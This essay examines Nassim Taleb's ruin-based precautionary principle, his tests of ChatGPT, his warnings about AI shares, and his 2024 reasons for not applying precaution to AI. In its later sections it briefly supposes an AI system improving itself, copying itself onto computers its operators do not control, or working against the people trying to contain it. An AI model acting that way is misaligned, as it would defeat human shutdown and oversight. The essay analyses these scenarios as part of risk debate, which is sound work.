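# Nassim Taleb on AI Risk, and How AI Safety Writers Use His Ruin Argument

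## The ruin argument and the precautionary principle built on it

The ruin argument holds that people should avoid any risk of ruin, meaning a loss from which the person or system exposed to it cannot recover, whatever ordinary benefits the risk might bring. Its best-known recent statement comes from the risk analyst Nassim Taleb, who built a version of the precautionary principle on it with four co-authors in 2014. People who fear that advanced AI could end in human extinction often argue in the same way. Some cite Taleb, while others use his terms without naming him. In the magazine *Nautilus*, for example, Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy (2023) put the burden of proof on AI companies and likened even "safer AI" to Russian roulette with humanity. Taleb himself declines to apply the argument to AI. In September 2024 he told the podcaster Joseph Walker, in *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*,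 that he had "problems with discussing AI in terms of precaution".

Taleb is a Lebanese-American statistician, essayist and former option trader who became famous with *The Black Swan*, a book about rare events with extreme consequences. Bloomberg introduces him as scientific adviser to Universa Investments, a firm that protects investors against market crashes.

### What the 2014 paper proposes

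In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) set out to define when precaution should override every other consideration. Taleb's co-authors were the philosopher Rupert Read, the mathematician Raphael Douady, and Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam of the New England Complex Systems Institute.

Their rule applies to any action or policy with a suspected risk of severe harm to the public domain, by which they mean general health or the environment worldwide. Under it, nobody should take such an action without "scientific near-certainty about its safety". Those who propose the action bear the burden of proof, so opponents do not have to show that it will cause harm.

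Older versions of the principle require less. The paper quotes one in a footnote, from the Rio Declaration, adopted at the United Nations' Earth Summit in 1992. Under it, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. That wording still lets states weigh costs. Taleb and his co-authors drop the weighing but apply their rule to far fewer things.

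They restrict it to harm that is both systemic and irreversible. Systemic harm can spread through a whole connected system instead of staying where it began. The paper's examples of irreversible harm are human extinction and the end of all life on the planet. The authors exclude vaccines, because whatever risk they carry is not systemic, and antibiotics, as long as their use stays limited in scale. Ordinary risk management applies to whatever falls outside the rule. Precaution may still be one consideration among several in those cases, as it was with cigarettes before the evidence against them was conclusive. The authors call the result a "non-naive" precautionary principle. Taleb told Walker that he wanted it to "tell you what is not precautionary", and complained that people had mistaken it for hostility to technology in general.

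The burden of proof is reversed because nobody can learn from ruin after it happens. Risk managers normally study past accidents or run trials, and then adjust. If the first accident is ruinous, the evidence comes too late to use, and a clean record before it is weak evidence of safety. Taleb (2020), writing with pandemics in mind, asked for "evidence of no harm" instead of "evidence of harm". He gave the example of a passenger who is unsure of the pilot's skills and gets off the plane.

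On this view, doubt is a reason against the action. The paper argues that people who distrust climate models therefore have more reason to be cautious about the climate. If the models are unreliable, the range of possible outcomes is wider in both directions, but only the bad end includes ruin. The chance of a better outcome does not make up for that, because a collapsed system cannot be restored.

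How anyone could meet the burden is less clear. Taleb and his co-authors also hold that controlled experiments cannot reveal every consequence of an action in a complex system, so testing seems unable to provide near-certainty. They propose that analysts instead study how a system is connected, which can establish whether harm could spread through it without identifying what the harm would be. In practice, then, an innovator meets the burden mainly by showing that a failure would stay local. The paper's policy advice is similar. It recommends putting up boundaries that stop shocks from spreading and, when there is a threat of ruin, removing whatever feeds it before adding new measures, since new measures can bring systemic risks of their own.

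### Why cost-benefit analysis drops out

A cost-benefit analysis multiplies each possible gain and loss by its probability and compares the totals. Suppose an action brings a benefit *B* but carries a probability *p* of ruin, which would bring a loss *C*. Its expected value is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pC*. Taleb and colleagues measure harm by how far destruction reaches and how long it lasts, so permanent destruction is an infinite loss. If *C* is infinite, the expected value is minus infinity for any *p* above zero, however large the finite benefit *B*. They add that losing everything is worse than ten times losing a tenth, because the future disappears along with the last part of the system.

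Taken literally, this step would rule out almost any action, and inaction too, because each has some remote chance of contributing to a catastrophe. If both options have an expected value of minus infinity, the calculation cannot rank them, and we must go back to comparing the probabilities. The paper limits the problem by treating some classes of risk as practically zero. It argues that ordinary natural variation cannot be ruinous on a planetary scale, because the Earth has come through trillions of such variations over three billion years. Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues also deny, on their project's web page, *The Precautionary Principle*, any connection with Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes belief in God worthwhile however improbable his existence. But the paper demands precaution only for a "genuine" risk of ruin, and treating the harm as infinite does not help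 anyone tell a genuine risk from a merely conceivable one.

### How small risks accumulate

The paper also makes an argument about repeated risk that does not depend on infinities. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb's technical book, explains it with a casino. If 100 people gamble for a day, the average of their results gives a fair estimate of the casino's edge, and one person going bust does not affect the others. But if one person plans to gamble for 100 days and goes bust on day 28, that person cannot play the remaining days. The average over many people is therefore a poor guide to what happens to one person over time. Humanity is in the position of the single gambler because it has only one planet.

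The 2014 paper states the mathematical result in words, and the formula behind it is short. Let each exposure carry the same chance *p* of ruin, independently of the others. The chance of surviving one exposure is 1 − *p*, and the chance of surviving *n* of them in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The chance of surviving a 1% risk of ruin 100 times is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the chance of ruin is about 63%. It rises to 99% after about 460 exposures. A smaller risk takes longer to reach the same levels. With the paper's own example, a risk of one in ten thousand, the chance of ruin reaches 63% after 10,000 exposures and 99% after about 46,000. For any fixed *p* above zero, the chance of survival approaches zero as *n* grows.

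Taleb and colleagues argue that calling a particular risk of ruin a one-off does not justify taking it. Anyone who finds one such risk reasonable has the same grounds for accepting the next, so accepting one amounts to a policy of accepting such risks. They conclude that society must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

That conclusion depends on *p* staying constant. Suppose instead that the risk starts at 1% and halves with each exposure. The chance of ever being ruined cannot exceed the sum of these risks, which stays below 2%, so the chance of survival stays above 98% however many exposures follow. *you must on average be improving to not guarantee failure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the general condition: if the chances of failure add up to a finite number, the probability of surviving forever is positive. Even if the risk starts at 50% and halves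 each time, the chance of never being ruined is about 29%.

The risk can also fall too slowly to prevent ruin. If it starts at 1% and falls to a half of that initial value, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, it approaches zero, but the sum of the risks grows without limit, so ruin is eventually certain. However, the chance of survival would drop to one half only after roughly 10³⁰ exposures. The table gives the chance of survival under each assumption.

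| Number of exposures | Risk stays at 1% | Risk falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … of 1% | Risk starts at 1% and halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 97% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% | 98% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 93% | 98% |
| Without end | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The theorem is thus an argument against running the same risk repeatedly. It is a much weaker argument against a danger that people face once or quickly learn to reduce. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a blog post on the mathematics of extinction, distinguishes "state risks", which last as long as the world remains in a certain condition, from "transition risks", which people run when moving from one condition to another. Under a constant state risk, the chance of survival decays exponentially. A transition risk does not build up in this way, so anyone who wants to forbid it needs a further premise, either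 that the same gamble will recur or that the loss would be so bad that even a small chance of it is unacceptable.

### Fat tails and multiplicative processes

Whether the principle covers a risk depends on the shape of the possible losses. A quantity is fat-tailed when its rare extreme values dominate its average or total. Wealth, for example, is fat-tailed. One person can be richer than the poorest two billion people together, so a single member may hold most of a large group's wealth. Body weight is thin-tailed, because nobody weighs as much as ten average adults and no individual makes much difference to a crowd's total. Harm in a thin-tailed domain builds up from many small events, while harm in a fat-tailed one comes mostly from the largest event, which may not have happened yet.

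The paper's appendix makes this exact. It draws the boundary at what statisticians call the subexponential class of distributions. Take two independent draws, *X*₁ and *X*₂, from the same distribution. The distribution belongs to the class if, as *x* becomes very large,

P(*X*₁ + *X*₂ > *x*) / P(*X*₁ > *x*) → 2.

As a threshold rises, the chance that the two draws together exceed it approaches twice the chance that a single draw does. An extreme total therefore almost always comes from one extreme draw, with the other adding very little.

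Multiplicative processes, in which each step scales the last, are a common source of such extremes. In Business Insider's *Nassim Taleb: Here's What People Don't Understand About Ebola*, from October 2014, Taleb used the example of the Ebola epidemic then under way in West Africa. Cases were doubling every 20 days, a rate that turns 100 cases into about 26 million within a year if nothing slows the spread. Cancer killed far more people at the time, but its rates were stable, and Taleb called the habit of ranking the two by current numbers "the empiricism of the idiots". He concluded that people should act early and at the source.

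Connections between the parts of a system let local trouble grow in this way. Many small harms average out to a predictable total if they are independent, but not if one can set off the next. Taleb and his colleagues give the financial crash of 2008 as an example. Data from the 1980s onwards had looked so calm that economists spoke of a "great moderation", but over the same period banks were becoming more dependent on one another, making it increasingly possible for a failure in one place to bring down the rest.

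The paper uses the two distinctions together to classify risks. It treats local risks, even fat-tailed ones, as acceptable if they are rigorously managed. It allows calculated risks when exposure is systemic but the tails are thin. It applies the precautionary principle only when exposure is systemic and the tails are fat. Taleb took the same position in the conversation with Walker, saying that "precaution requires fat tails", at least for the large-scale precaution that concerns him.

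He also argued there that one should assume a poorly understood process has fat tails unless something known about it rules them out, as biology rules out a person five kilometres tall. He knows of no such limit for contagion or prices. His reason for this default is that a single extreme event is enough to refute a thin-tailed model, whereas a long quiet period does not refute a fat-tailed one. The default gives the framework much of its force in unfamiliar territory, because optimists then have to name the mechanism that keeps losses bounded.

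### The verdicts on nuclear energy and modified crops

"The Precautionary Principle" reaches different conclusions about two contested technologies, nuclear energy and genetically modified crops. It exempts nuclear energy in small quantities because the dangers are well studied and an accident does its damage within a limited area. As Taleb put it to Walker, a small reactor exploding in California does not affect one in Bogotá. Nuclear power used on a large enough scale would fall under the principle. The paper applies the principle to genetically modified crops at any scale because they can breed with wild plants and spread beyond recall, and food made from them reaches nearly everyone. It argues that traditional breeding differs because its mistakes die out locally over generations before they can spread. Taleb told Walker that he does not object to research into modifying organisms, only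 to their release.

Biologically minded critics rejected the verdict on crops. *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), a blog post on an earlier draft, called the argument mathematically rigorous but too absolute and biologically naive. The Parrott Lab at the University of Georgia described the fear this way: a modified gene makes a crop so attractive that farmers plant it everywhere, then a disease destroys the crop and humanity starves. The lab objected that this scenario ignores biological constraints. These critics dispute whether the harm could spread that far, but they do not challenge the survival formula. The formula cannot settle that question for crops or anything else, so someone has to judge from knowledge of the technology whether it could lead to global ruin.

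Taleb and colleagues describe the principle on their project page as "not limited to" modified crops. That leaves at least three explanations for why Taleb and the safety writers who use his argument disagree about AI. They may disagree about what AI can do. Someone who expects superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, sees a route to ruin that someone who expects fallible office software does not. The safety writers may instead be misapplying the framework, if the harms they fear from AI are not systemic and irreversible in the paper's sense. Or Taleb may be inconsistent, if he asks people who worry about AI for evidence of danger after asking the makers of modified crops for evidence of safety.

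## What Taleb has said about chatbots, work and AI investments

Much of what Taleb has said about AI is unrelated to ruin. Since early 2023 he has discussed it as a user who tests chatbots on subjects he knows, and as an adviser to investors who wonder whether AI shares are worth their price. These remarks show what he thinks the technology can do.

### The tests of 2023 and the verdict of 2024

In February 2023 Taleb posted that ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, confirmed his idea of "verbalism", his word for using terms fluently without a firm grasp of what they refer to. The financial news site Benzinga interpreted the post as satisfaction with the chatbot. He may have meant, less kindly, that ChatGPT shows how much human talk is also fluent but lacks understanding. Benzinga's report doesn't settle which he meant.

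Later that month he lost his temper when ChatGPT kept giving him wrong links to a cycling map of Atlanta, and he announced that he was "done with it". He also shared another user's screenshot in which the chatbot apologised for the links and called Taleb its "favorite flâneur".

He kept using ChatGPT anyway. In May 2023 he complained that it caught the obvious but missed the ironies of history, according to Benzinga's *Nassim Nicholas Taleb Exposes ChatGPT's Achilles Heel*. In July he posted a faulty reference involving a Scottish geneticist from the paid version, and Benzinga's *'Black Swan' Author Doesn't Want You To Write Your Research Paper* reported that he doubted it was fit for serious scholarship. This report relies on press coverage for all these 2023 remarks, not on the posts themselves.

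Taleb's best-known verdict on ChatGPT comes from a post of 18 February 2024, which Benzinga embedded in its report. He wrote that ChatGPT "is ONLY useable if you know the subject very, very well", because it makes embarrassing mistakes "that only a connoisseur can detect". In his example, ChatGPT had explained "bar", the Aramaic word for "son", as a Yiddish shift in pronunciation. He ended by asking, "So if you must know the subject, why use ChatGPT?"

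In the replies, one user compared the chatbot to a personal assistant, not the smartest on the planet, whose work you can correct and direct, and said that this suited programming well. Such an assistant can be useful because checking an answer can take less time than producing one. Another user, whose job carries stiff legal penalties for mistakes, agreed with Taleb that the risk was too great. Both can be right, because whether a chatbot is worth using depends on how easily the user can find an error and how serious the consequences are if they miss one. Benzinga reported that, in the same thread, Taleb said he used ChatGPT himself to write condolence letters, though he also mentioned invented quotations.

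He returned to the subject in June 2024 after asking ChatGPT for the Latin name of Saint Sassine, an early Christian martyr. The cryptocurrency news site U.Today described a screenshot in which ChatGPT kept suggesting names and he kept answering "no". He concluded that it talks nonsense when it does not know the answer. U.Today's *'Black Swan' Author Taleb Blasts ChatGPT's Fundamental AI Mechanism* (2024) says he repeated the criticism at the end of the month, but it paraphrases his post rather than quoting it. Some users asked why he never criticised Microsoft's Copilot, a rival assistant, and he did not reply.

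These examples show that ChatGPT made such mistakes, but not how often, because Taleb posted the failures that struck him and did not count the successes. He also drew several of his questions from ancient languages and the history of the eastern Mediterranean. He knows more about these subjects than most users, so he is a good judge of the answers, including wrong ones that might convince other people, but his questions are not representative of what people ask.

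### His account of how language models work

In the September 2024 interview with Walker, Taleb gave an explanation for the errors. He credited it to the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram, who had sent him a blog post on the subject and then published a book.

ChatGPT runs on a language model, an AI system trained to predict text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It does not always pick the most probable word, so the same question can produce different answers. Taleb called this "probability matching". Elsewhere in the interview he explained the term with two outcomes, one that comes up 60% of the time and another that comes up 40% of the time. Someone who matches probabilities bets on the first 60% of the time and on the second 40% of the time, and is right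 in 52% of cases (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), whereas someone who always bets on the first is right in 60%. Psychologists have called matching irrational for this reason. Taleb defends it in people and animals, and says it is the right way to divide a stake among ten horses, so his objection to language models is not that they are random.

A search engine looks for a page that states the fact. Taleb objects that a language model instead uses probabilities that reflect how things tend to occur together, so its answers reproduce the consensus. When the truth is an exception to the usual pattern, the model is likely to give the pattern instead.

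Taleb had tested this with a question designed to trick ChatGPT. He asked whom a diplomat named Carathéodory had represented at the Congress of Berlin, where the European powers met in 1878 to redraw the map of the Balkans after a war against the Ottoman Empire. ChatGPT answered that he was the foreign minister of Greece, but he represented the opposite side, the Ottoman Empire. A well-read person would guess the same as ChatGPT without looking it up, because the name is Greek and Greece had a stake in the outcome. Taleb recalled that an article in the London *Times* of the period had remarked on how odd it was for a representative of the Muslim world to have a Greek name.

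This is the same error that Benzinga reported in May 2023. It supports his account better than the cycling links do, because those web addresses were made up in the right form, whereas the wrong Carathéodory came from a sound inference from typical cases to one that is not typical. The "bar" mistake looks similar, since Yiddish is a likely guess for a word familiar from Jewish ceremonies. His account also explains why he could use ChatGPT for condolence letters, which are supposed to say what people usually say.

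Walker had asked why language models had not produced original scientific insights, and suggested that they might be "fundamentally Gaussian", staying near the middle of a thin-tailed bell curve. Taleb said this was not the reason. He said a model's randomness might one day produce an insight by mistake, but as long as the model makes no mistakes, it represents what is already out there, which he called the reverse of scientific research.

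Taleb supported this with an example from business. He said that if an idea for a company makes sense, somebody else has already thought of it, so the money is in things that people have not considered. Universa has a similar adage about options, which are contracts that pay out if a price moves far enough. It says not to buy an option if you have a reason to, because other people will have the same reason. Taleb argued that ChatGPT gives its users what makes sense on current information and does not look for the exception, so genuine insight from it would be "exactly in reverse of the way it was modelled". He allowed that someone might modify it to say only what makes no sense, and thought that this "would hit one day".

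The weak step in this argument is the inference that likely words lead to familiar conclusions. Every step of a long proof can look ordinary to a mathematician, and the proof can still reach a new result. Taleb's reasoning works better for ideas that are valuable because most people reject them, such as an unpopular trade, than for results that follow from enough correct reasoning. The new mathematics that AI systems have produced since the interview is evidence against his reasoning as a general rule.

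### Learning, work and whether his opinion rose

On 23 August 2025 Taleb wrote that AI might take the place of medical school, above all for people who teach themselves, even if it "cannot replace doctors (yet)". He added that AI "remains more educational than operational", meaning that it was better at teaching the work than at doing it. U.Today reported the post in *Stunning AI Prediction Comes From 'The Black Swan' Author Nassim Taleb* (2025), and the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC hosts a copy of the story with the full text. U.Today took the "(yet)" as a hint that doctors might be replaceable later.

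This is a large change from February 2024, when Taleb warned off users who did not know their subject very, very well. Somebody teaching themselves medicine is such a user. Taleb did not explain the change. He may have been responding to improvements in the tools over the intervening eighteen months. He may also think that errors matter less in study, because a student can check an answer against a textbook before any patient depends on it. The contrast between "educational" and "operational" fits the second explanation, but one short post is not enough evidence to establish it.

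In June 2026 Taleb praised Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, for its grasp of his own hedging strategy. Few people are better placed to judge an answer on that subject, so his praise is some evidence that this one answer was good. It is also compatible with what he wrote in 2024, because he is the connoisseur who would catch a mistake about his own strategy.

Taleb came to think more highly of chatbots as sources of information and instruction. He gave up on one in irritation, but later saw chatbots as a possible substitute for medical school. The evidence for this change is thin. It consists of occasional posts about different products on different tasks, and some of the early complaints may reflect passing frustration more than a settled opinion. He was also never wholly dismissive, since he told Walker in 2024 that there are many things AI can do "that helps". There is no sign that he changed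 his mind about whether chatbots can produce original insight. His account of language models allowed from the start that they could represent existing knowledge, which is what explaining medicine or a published trading strategy requires.

Taleb has said less about jobs. His remark on doctors covers only one profession and does not predict what will happen to it. His warnings about software are about companies, which can go bankrupt whether demand for their employees' skills rises or falls.

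### The warnings about AI shares

Taleb thought highly of AI as a business even while he was posting ChatGPT's mistakes. On 11 October 2024 he told Bloomberg Television that markets were more fragile than they had been in the past 20 years, perhaps 30. A few companies linked to AI accounted for most of the rise in the S&P 500, the main index of large American shares. Business Insider's *Collapse risks loom as markets are the most fragile they've been* (2024) quotes him as saying that AI "is going to be the best investment. But maybe not at these firms". A post carried by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance has him saying "probably", which makes the forecast weaker. He compared the situation to early web search, when everybody used AltaVista until everybody switched to Google. His other worries included Western debt and how easily a foreign shock could now spread.

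On 27 January 2025 shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17%, erasing $589 billion, the largest one-day loss of value for any company up to then. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that it could build advanced AI much more cheaply than its American rivals, and investors began to doubt how many expensive chips the industry would need. Taleb spoke to Bloomberg that evening. Basak (2025), in *Black Swan's Taleb says Nvidia rout is hint of what's coming*, quotes him as calling the fall "the beginning of an adjustment of people to reality". He said that a future fall could be two or three times as large. He thought investors had bid up AI companies without knowing how the technology works or how the companies would succeed. Ma (2025), in *'The Black Swan' author warns future selloffs could be 2-3 times worse*, adds that he again used Google and AltaVista to argue that the first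 company in a field often loses its lead.

Taleb gave his next warning in another Bloomberg interview, in Miami, which Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?* dates to 23 February 2026. He said that markets overestimated the staying power of the AI leaders and underpriced the risk of a large fall, and that some software companies might fail. Reports differ on how strongly he put the last point. BB.LV's *The Author of 'The Black Swan' Predicted Mass Bankruptcies* (2026) and Fahrutdinov's *Black Swan author predicts mass bankruptcies in the software sector* both refer to mass bankruptcies in their headlines. But BB.LV's text says only that he "does not rule out" failures in certain segments, and Finance News Network's *Taleb Warns of AI-Driven Market Fragility* calls them probable in parts of the industry. The milder wording is safer because two of these reports limit the warning to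 parts of the sector and none of the four is a transcript.

The remark is also only weak evidence that he thought AI tools had become powerful, because he gave unstable technology, fierce competition and geopolitics as the causes. According to Asia Business Daily, Bloomberg, not Taleb, added the fear, then common among investors, that easier coding would let AI tools displace software companies.

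In October 2026 he spoke to Bloomberg Television again, at the Greenwich Economic Forum, an investment conference. InternetUA's Ukrainian report, *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ* (2026), says he criticised "naive investors" who reason that if AI changes the world, the companies developing it must make their shareholders rich. He gave personal computers as a counterexample. Apple helped create the market and later nearly went bankrupt, and IBM took the lead and then had its own crisis. The report mixes his remarks with the site's commentary and garbles the name of another computer pioneer, so its details may be unreliable. A Chinese report from the same week, 金融界's *“黑天鹅之父”塔勒布：股市尾部风险空前，建议投资者对冲而非预测* (2026), gives the same argument more briefly and adds his advice to look beyond the model developers to infrastructure and to businesses that gain from using AI.

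Taleb's message hardly changed in two years. He said that somebody will make a great deal of money from AI, that nobody can tell who, and that investors are pricing shares as if the current leaders will. He has an interest in persuading investors that they need protection, because Universa sells it, and Universa held the February 2026 event. Basak notes that not all his gloomy predictions have come true. Taleb warned early in 2023 that investors were unprepared for higher interest rates, but by January 2025 American shares had risen by almost 50%.

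He would answer that such a tally misses the point, because he is not predicting that shares will fall. He told Walker that as a trader he had sometimes bet against a market he thought more likely to rise than fall. If shares have a 90% chance of rising 1% and a 10% chance of falling 20%, a rise is much more likely, but the average result is a loss of 1.1%. Universa accordingly tells its clients to spend a small part of their money on protection rather than sell their shares. This position is coherent, but it makes his warnings hard to test, because a long rise in the market is consistent with them.

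### Why doubts about the companies do not settle the danger

These warnings don't imply that AI is either dangerous or safe. Whether AI could cause a catastrophe depends on what the systems can do and how well people control them, while a company's ability to keep its lead depends on its rivals, its costs and the price that investors paid for its shares. A technology can also spread after a leading company fails. In Taleb's favourite comparison, AltaVista lost to Google, but web search still spread across the world.

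AI shares can fall even when the technology advances. DeepSeek alarmed Nvidia's shareholders because it had made capable AI cheaper to build. That gives people who fear advanced AI no reassurance, because cheaper methods let more developers build it. A long slump could slow research by cutting off money for chips and data centres, but that would delay the most capable systems without settling what they might do.

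The remedy Taleb recommends, insurance, is also a financial one. An investor can insure against a crash because people will be left afterwards to pay and collect the claim, but human extinction would leave nobody to do either.

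## Taleb's reasons for not applying precaution to AI

Taleb's main statement on whether AI could cause a catastrophe is a short exchange in his interview with Walker, who published it on 20 September 2024. Taleb was speaking unscripted, so some of the wording is loose and one important sentence breaks off.

### The exchange

Walker began with a worry about precaution in general. One can tell a story in which almost any risk multiplies and spreads, he said, and governments cannot prepare for all of them. Taleb replied that the non-naive principle has restrictions for this reason. He and his co-authors oppose only "some classes of engineering", those with irreversible effects and a "huge standard error", meaning that nobody can estimate the effects at all precisely. His example was Mao Zedong's campaign to exterminate China's sparrows. Sparrows eat insects, so the insects multiplied, and Taleb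 blamed the campaign for the Great Famine that followed. (Historians give more weight to Mao's farming and grain policies.)

The conversation turned to the difference between developing a technology and deploying it, and then to AI. Walker granted that AI at the time did no systemic harm and did not call for the precautionary principle. He asked about the point at which AI might become capable of recursive self-improvement, where AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster.

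Taleb interrupted to say that he did not "immediately see" why anyone should stop AI. He took the fear to be that robots would reproduce, form a colony and take over the world. He called this "a stretch of the imagination", given that a robot cannot climb stairs, and said there were bigger problems to worry about. Some legged robots could already climb stairs, but his point was that machines were still clumsy in the physical world.

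Walker answered that most people who think about AI risk do not see robotics as the constraint. Taleb asked what the worry was, suggested autonomy, and then answered that you can shut down your computer, after which it "no longer impacts our life here". He started to say what AI would need to be "systemic", mentioned "the information systems" and broke off. He did not come back to them, although computer networks are the most obvious way for harm from software to spread.

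Taleb found it strange that people who "couldn't understand the GMO threat" were now "obsessing over AI", and he attributed their obsession to surprise at what AI can do. He added that for AI to become autonomous, like a colony of humans, "you have so many steps to make".

Some people may fear AI because it surprised them, but that has no bearing on whether they are right. It is fair to ask anyone who dismissed Taleb's warning about crops but accepts one about AI what makes AI different. One possible answer is that a sufficiently capable AI system could work against the people trying to contain it, which no crop can do.

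Walker didn't accept that the steps were separate obstacles. Once AI can make itself smarter, he said, robotics and the other problems become much easier to solve. In terms of probability, the two men were talking about different factors of the same product:

P(all the steps) = P(first step) × P(the remaining steps, given the first).

A long list of steps is reassuring if the last factor is small. Walker argued that it is large, and that nearly everything therefore depends on whether AI can automate AI research. Taleb did not dispute this. He said, "Okay, then let's see if it can do that." Asked what should happen if it could, he answered, "Let's worry about it. Then you put constraints." He added that you can't put constraints on research ahead of time, and that the discussion was speculative.

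### His argument, step by step

Taleb did not lay these remarks out as an argument. The following version makes them as strong as his words and his framework allow.

1. A rule that overrides every other consideration should apply only where there is an identifiable route to harm that is both systemic and irreversible.
2. AI at present offers no such route. People can switch a program off, and many unsolved problems lie between today's systems and machines that could sustain themselves.
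3. Nobody should restrict research in advance because of what it might lead to.
4. If AI gains an ability that opens such a route, for example by improving itself, people will notice and can impose constraints before the harm becomes irreversible.
5. So precaution gives no reason to stop AI now.

Most of this argument is Taleb's, but his conclusion depends on two assumptions he did not state, that people would notice the new ability and that the constraints would come in time.

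The best reason for demanding a route is Walker's opening objection. An imaginative person can connect any invention to the end of the world, and a principle that forbids everything doesn't help anyone choose. Taleb had made a similar point a year earlier to the podcaster Tim Ferriss (2023). He said that people wrongly think the precautionary principle "multiplies into zillions of regulations", when the rules of what can go wrong are simple and few. He mocked European officials who regulate vacuum cleaners but did not think of Covid. He also ranked pandemics first and wars a close second for the fatness of their tails, which suggests the bigger problems he had in mind.

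Precaution does not require knowing in detail how the harm would happen. Before the sparrow campaign, nobody needed to predict a plague of insects to see that the government was intervening across a whole country in a food web it did not understand. Precaution depends on whether harm in one place makes harm elsewhere more likely. Taleb's simple test, which he gave Ferriss, was that if he drowns in a swimming pool, his neighbour is no more likely to drown, but if he dies of Covid, his neighbour is more likely to die of it too. He also used insurance as a test, saying that a risk someone can insure, such as a thousand nuclear reactors instead of one, has thin tails, while one that nobody can insure has fat tails.

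By the swimming-pool test, the chatbot errors Taleb had collected look harmless on a global scale. A false answer about the Congress of Berlin misleads only the person who asked.

His remark about shutting down the computer supports the argument better than the one about stairs, because it bears on both conditions of the principle. People who can always switch a program off can stop its harm before it becomes permanent, and the harm stays local if the program cannot act outside its machine. An AI system that copied itself onto computers its operators did not control would remove both safeguards, even without a robot's body. Anyone who accepts Taleb's framework but rejects his conclusion should therefore focus on whether people could shut such a system down.

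Taleb assumed that constraints would come in time but gave no argument for this. One possible argument is that AI is likely to take over AI research gradually, so there should be signs before the process runs by itself. Rules written then would also fit the actual systems better than rules written years earlier. But people would have to recognise the signs, agree on what they meant and act against companies that would gain a lot from continuing. His advice to wait is less useful if there is little time between the first clear sign and the loss of control.

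His answer also differs from the precautionary principle he helped write, which requires only a "suspected risk". In the interview, he wanted to see an event first. The two positions are consistent only if the suspicion about AI is too far-fetched to count, so his whole argument depends on the second premise, that no route to ruin is visible.

### Research and release

In the interview, Walker suggested that precaution must apply only to the deployment of a technology, not to research. Otherwise, someone ought to have burned the pea plants that Gregor Mendel bred in the nineteenth century to work out laws of heredity, since his discoveries could eventually lead to modified crops. Taleb agreed. He said that he and his co-authors oppose putting modified organisms into nature, but not research into whether an organism can be modified. "You can't stop research," he added. "People can do research."

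"You can't" might mean that stopping research is impossible or that it is wrong. The next sentence sounds like permission, which favors the second reading, and that reading also fits his argument better. If research were unstoppable, the constraints he would accept on self-improving AI would fail too, because they would have to constrain AI research.

There is a good reason to allow research on genetically modified crops but not their release. Taleb told Ferriss that scientists know much more about genetics in an individual than about how genes spread in a population. A modified plant in a sealed greenhouse can go wrong without affecting anyone outside, and the researchers learn something from it. Once the plant is in open fields, it can't be recalled. Taleb also objects that modification jumps many steps at once, and he quoted a saying he got from his co-author Rupert Read, that if your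 horse is blind, you should ride it slowly.

The distinction between research and release exempts only part of what AI companies do. Training a model and testing it in a laboratory is research, but offering it to the public is a release in any ordinary sense of the word. So Taleb exempts chatbots because he sees no systemic harm in them, not because they are research. Walker had already conceded that the systems of 2024 posed no such harm.

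The distinction works for systems still in the laboratory only as long as the laboratory contains them. A modified plant does very little until someone plants it, but a virologist infected with a dangerous pathogen may carry it home, so virologists who study such pathogens work under strict rules that apply before any accident. The scenario Walker described is closer to the virologists' case. AI would be automating AI research inside the company that built it, so the dangerous step would come during the research, before anything that looks like a release.

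Someone defending Taleb could define "release" more broadly as any step that lets an AI system act outside its test environment, such as giving it open internet access or the ability to start copies of itself. This definition would stay close to his reasoning about crops and leave most research unrestricted. But it would also require limiting some experiments in advance, which he told Walker one can't do.

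### What would change his answer

Taleb said that he saw no immediate reason to stop AI, and that he would accept constraints if it began to automate its own research. He did not say that AI could never be ruinous or improve itself. His acceptance of constraints under that condition was brief, but it is more notable because he generally resists hypothetical questions. When Walker asked earlier whether the success of a rival school of forecasters would change his mind, he complained, "I don't like these conditionals".

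Taleb returned to AI near the end of the interview, while complaining about officials who do not understand fat tails, which he called his department. He said that people who do understand them start thinking differently about AI, and added, "Once AI starts multiplying, let me know."

"Multiplying" might refer to robots that build robots, which is the picture he had given earlier. It could as easily cover programs that copy themselves or abilities that compound as AI improves AI. Each of these would be a multiplicative process, which is the kind of process that concerns him because of how badly it defeats forecasts. He had explained the problem in the same interview with Covid. Let a quantity start at *W*₀ and grow at a rate *r* for a time *t*:

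*W*ₜ = *W*₀e^(*rt*).

A modest uncertainty about the rate becomes a huge uncertainty about the result. To see how, suppose that the growth rate is expected to be 10% a year, but that nobody knows it exactly and the uncertainty follows what statisticians call an exponential distribution, which has thin tails. The chance that the quantity grows by more than a factor of *k* is then

P(*W*ₜ / *W*₀ > *k*) = *k*^(−10/*t*).

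The chance of more than tenfold growth is one in ten billion after one year, 1% after five years and 10% after ten. Growth at a steady 10% would multiply the quantity by only about 2.7 in ten years. From the tenth year on, the quantity's average size across all possible growth rates is infinite, even though the average rate is only 10%. In reality some limit would stop the growth, as the size of the population limits an epidemic, but that limit may be far beyond what people can bear.

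If the number or abilities of AI systems grew like this, the risk from AI could have the fat tails that Taleb requires for precaution. That would not settle whether the harm could also spread everywhere and become permanent. Taleb did not say how much of the work of AI research AI would have to do to count as automating it, who should decide, or what the constraints would be. For pandemics he recommends reducing connections, for instance by testing travellers at borders. The equivalent for AI might be keeping certain systems off open networks, but he has not proposed it.

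### Other statements, before and after 2024

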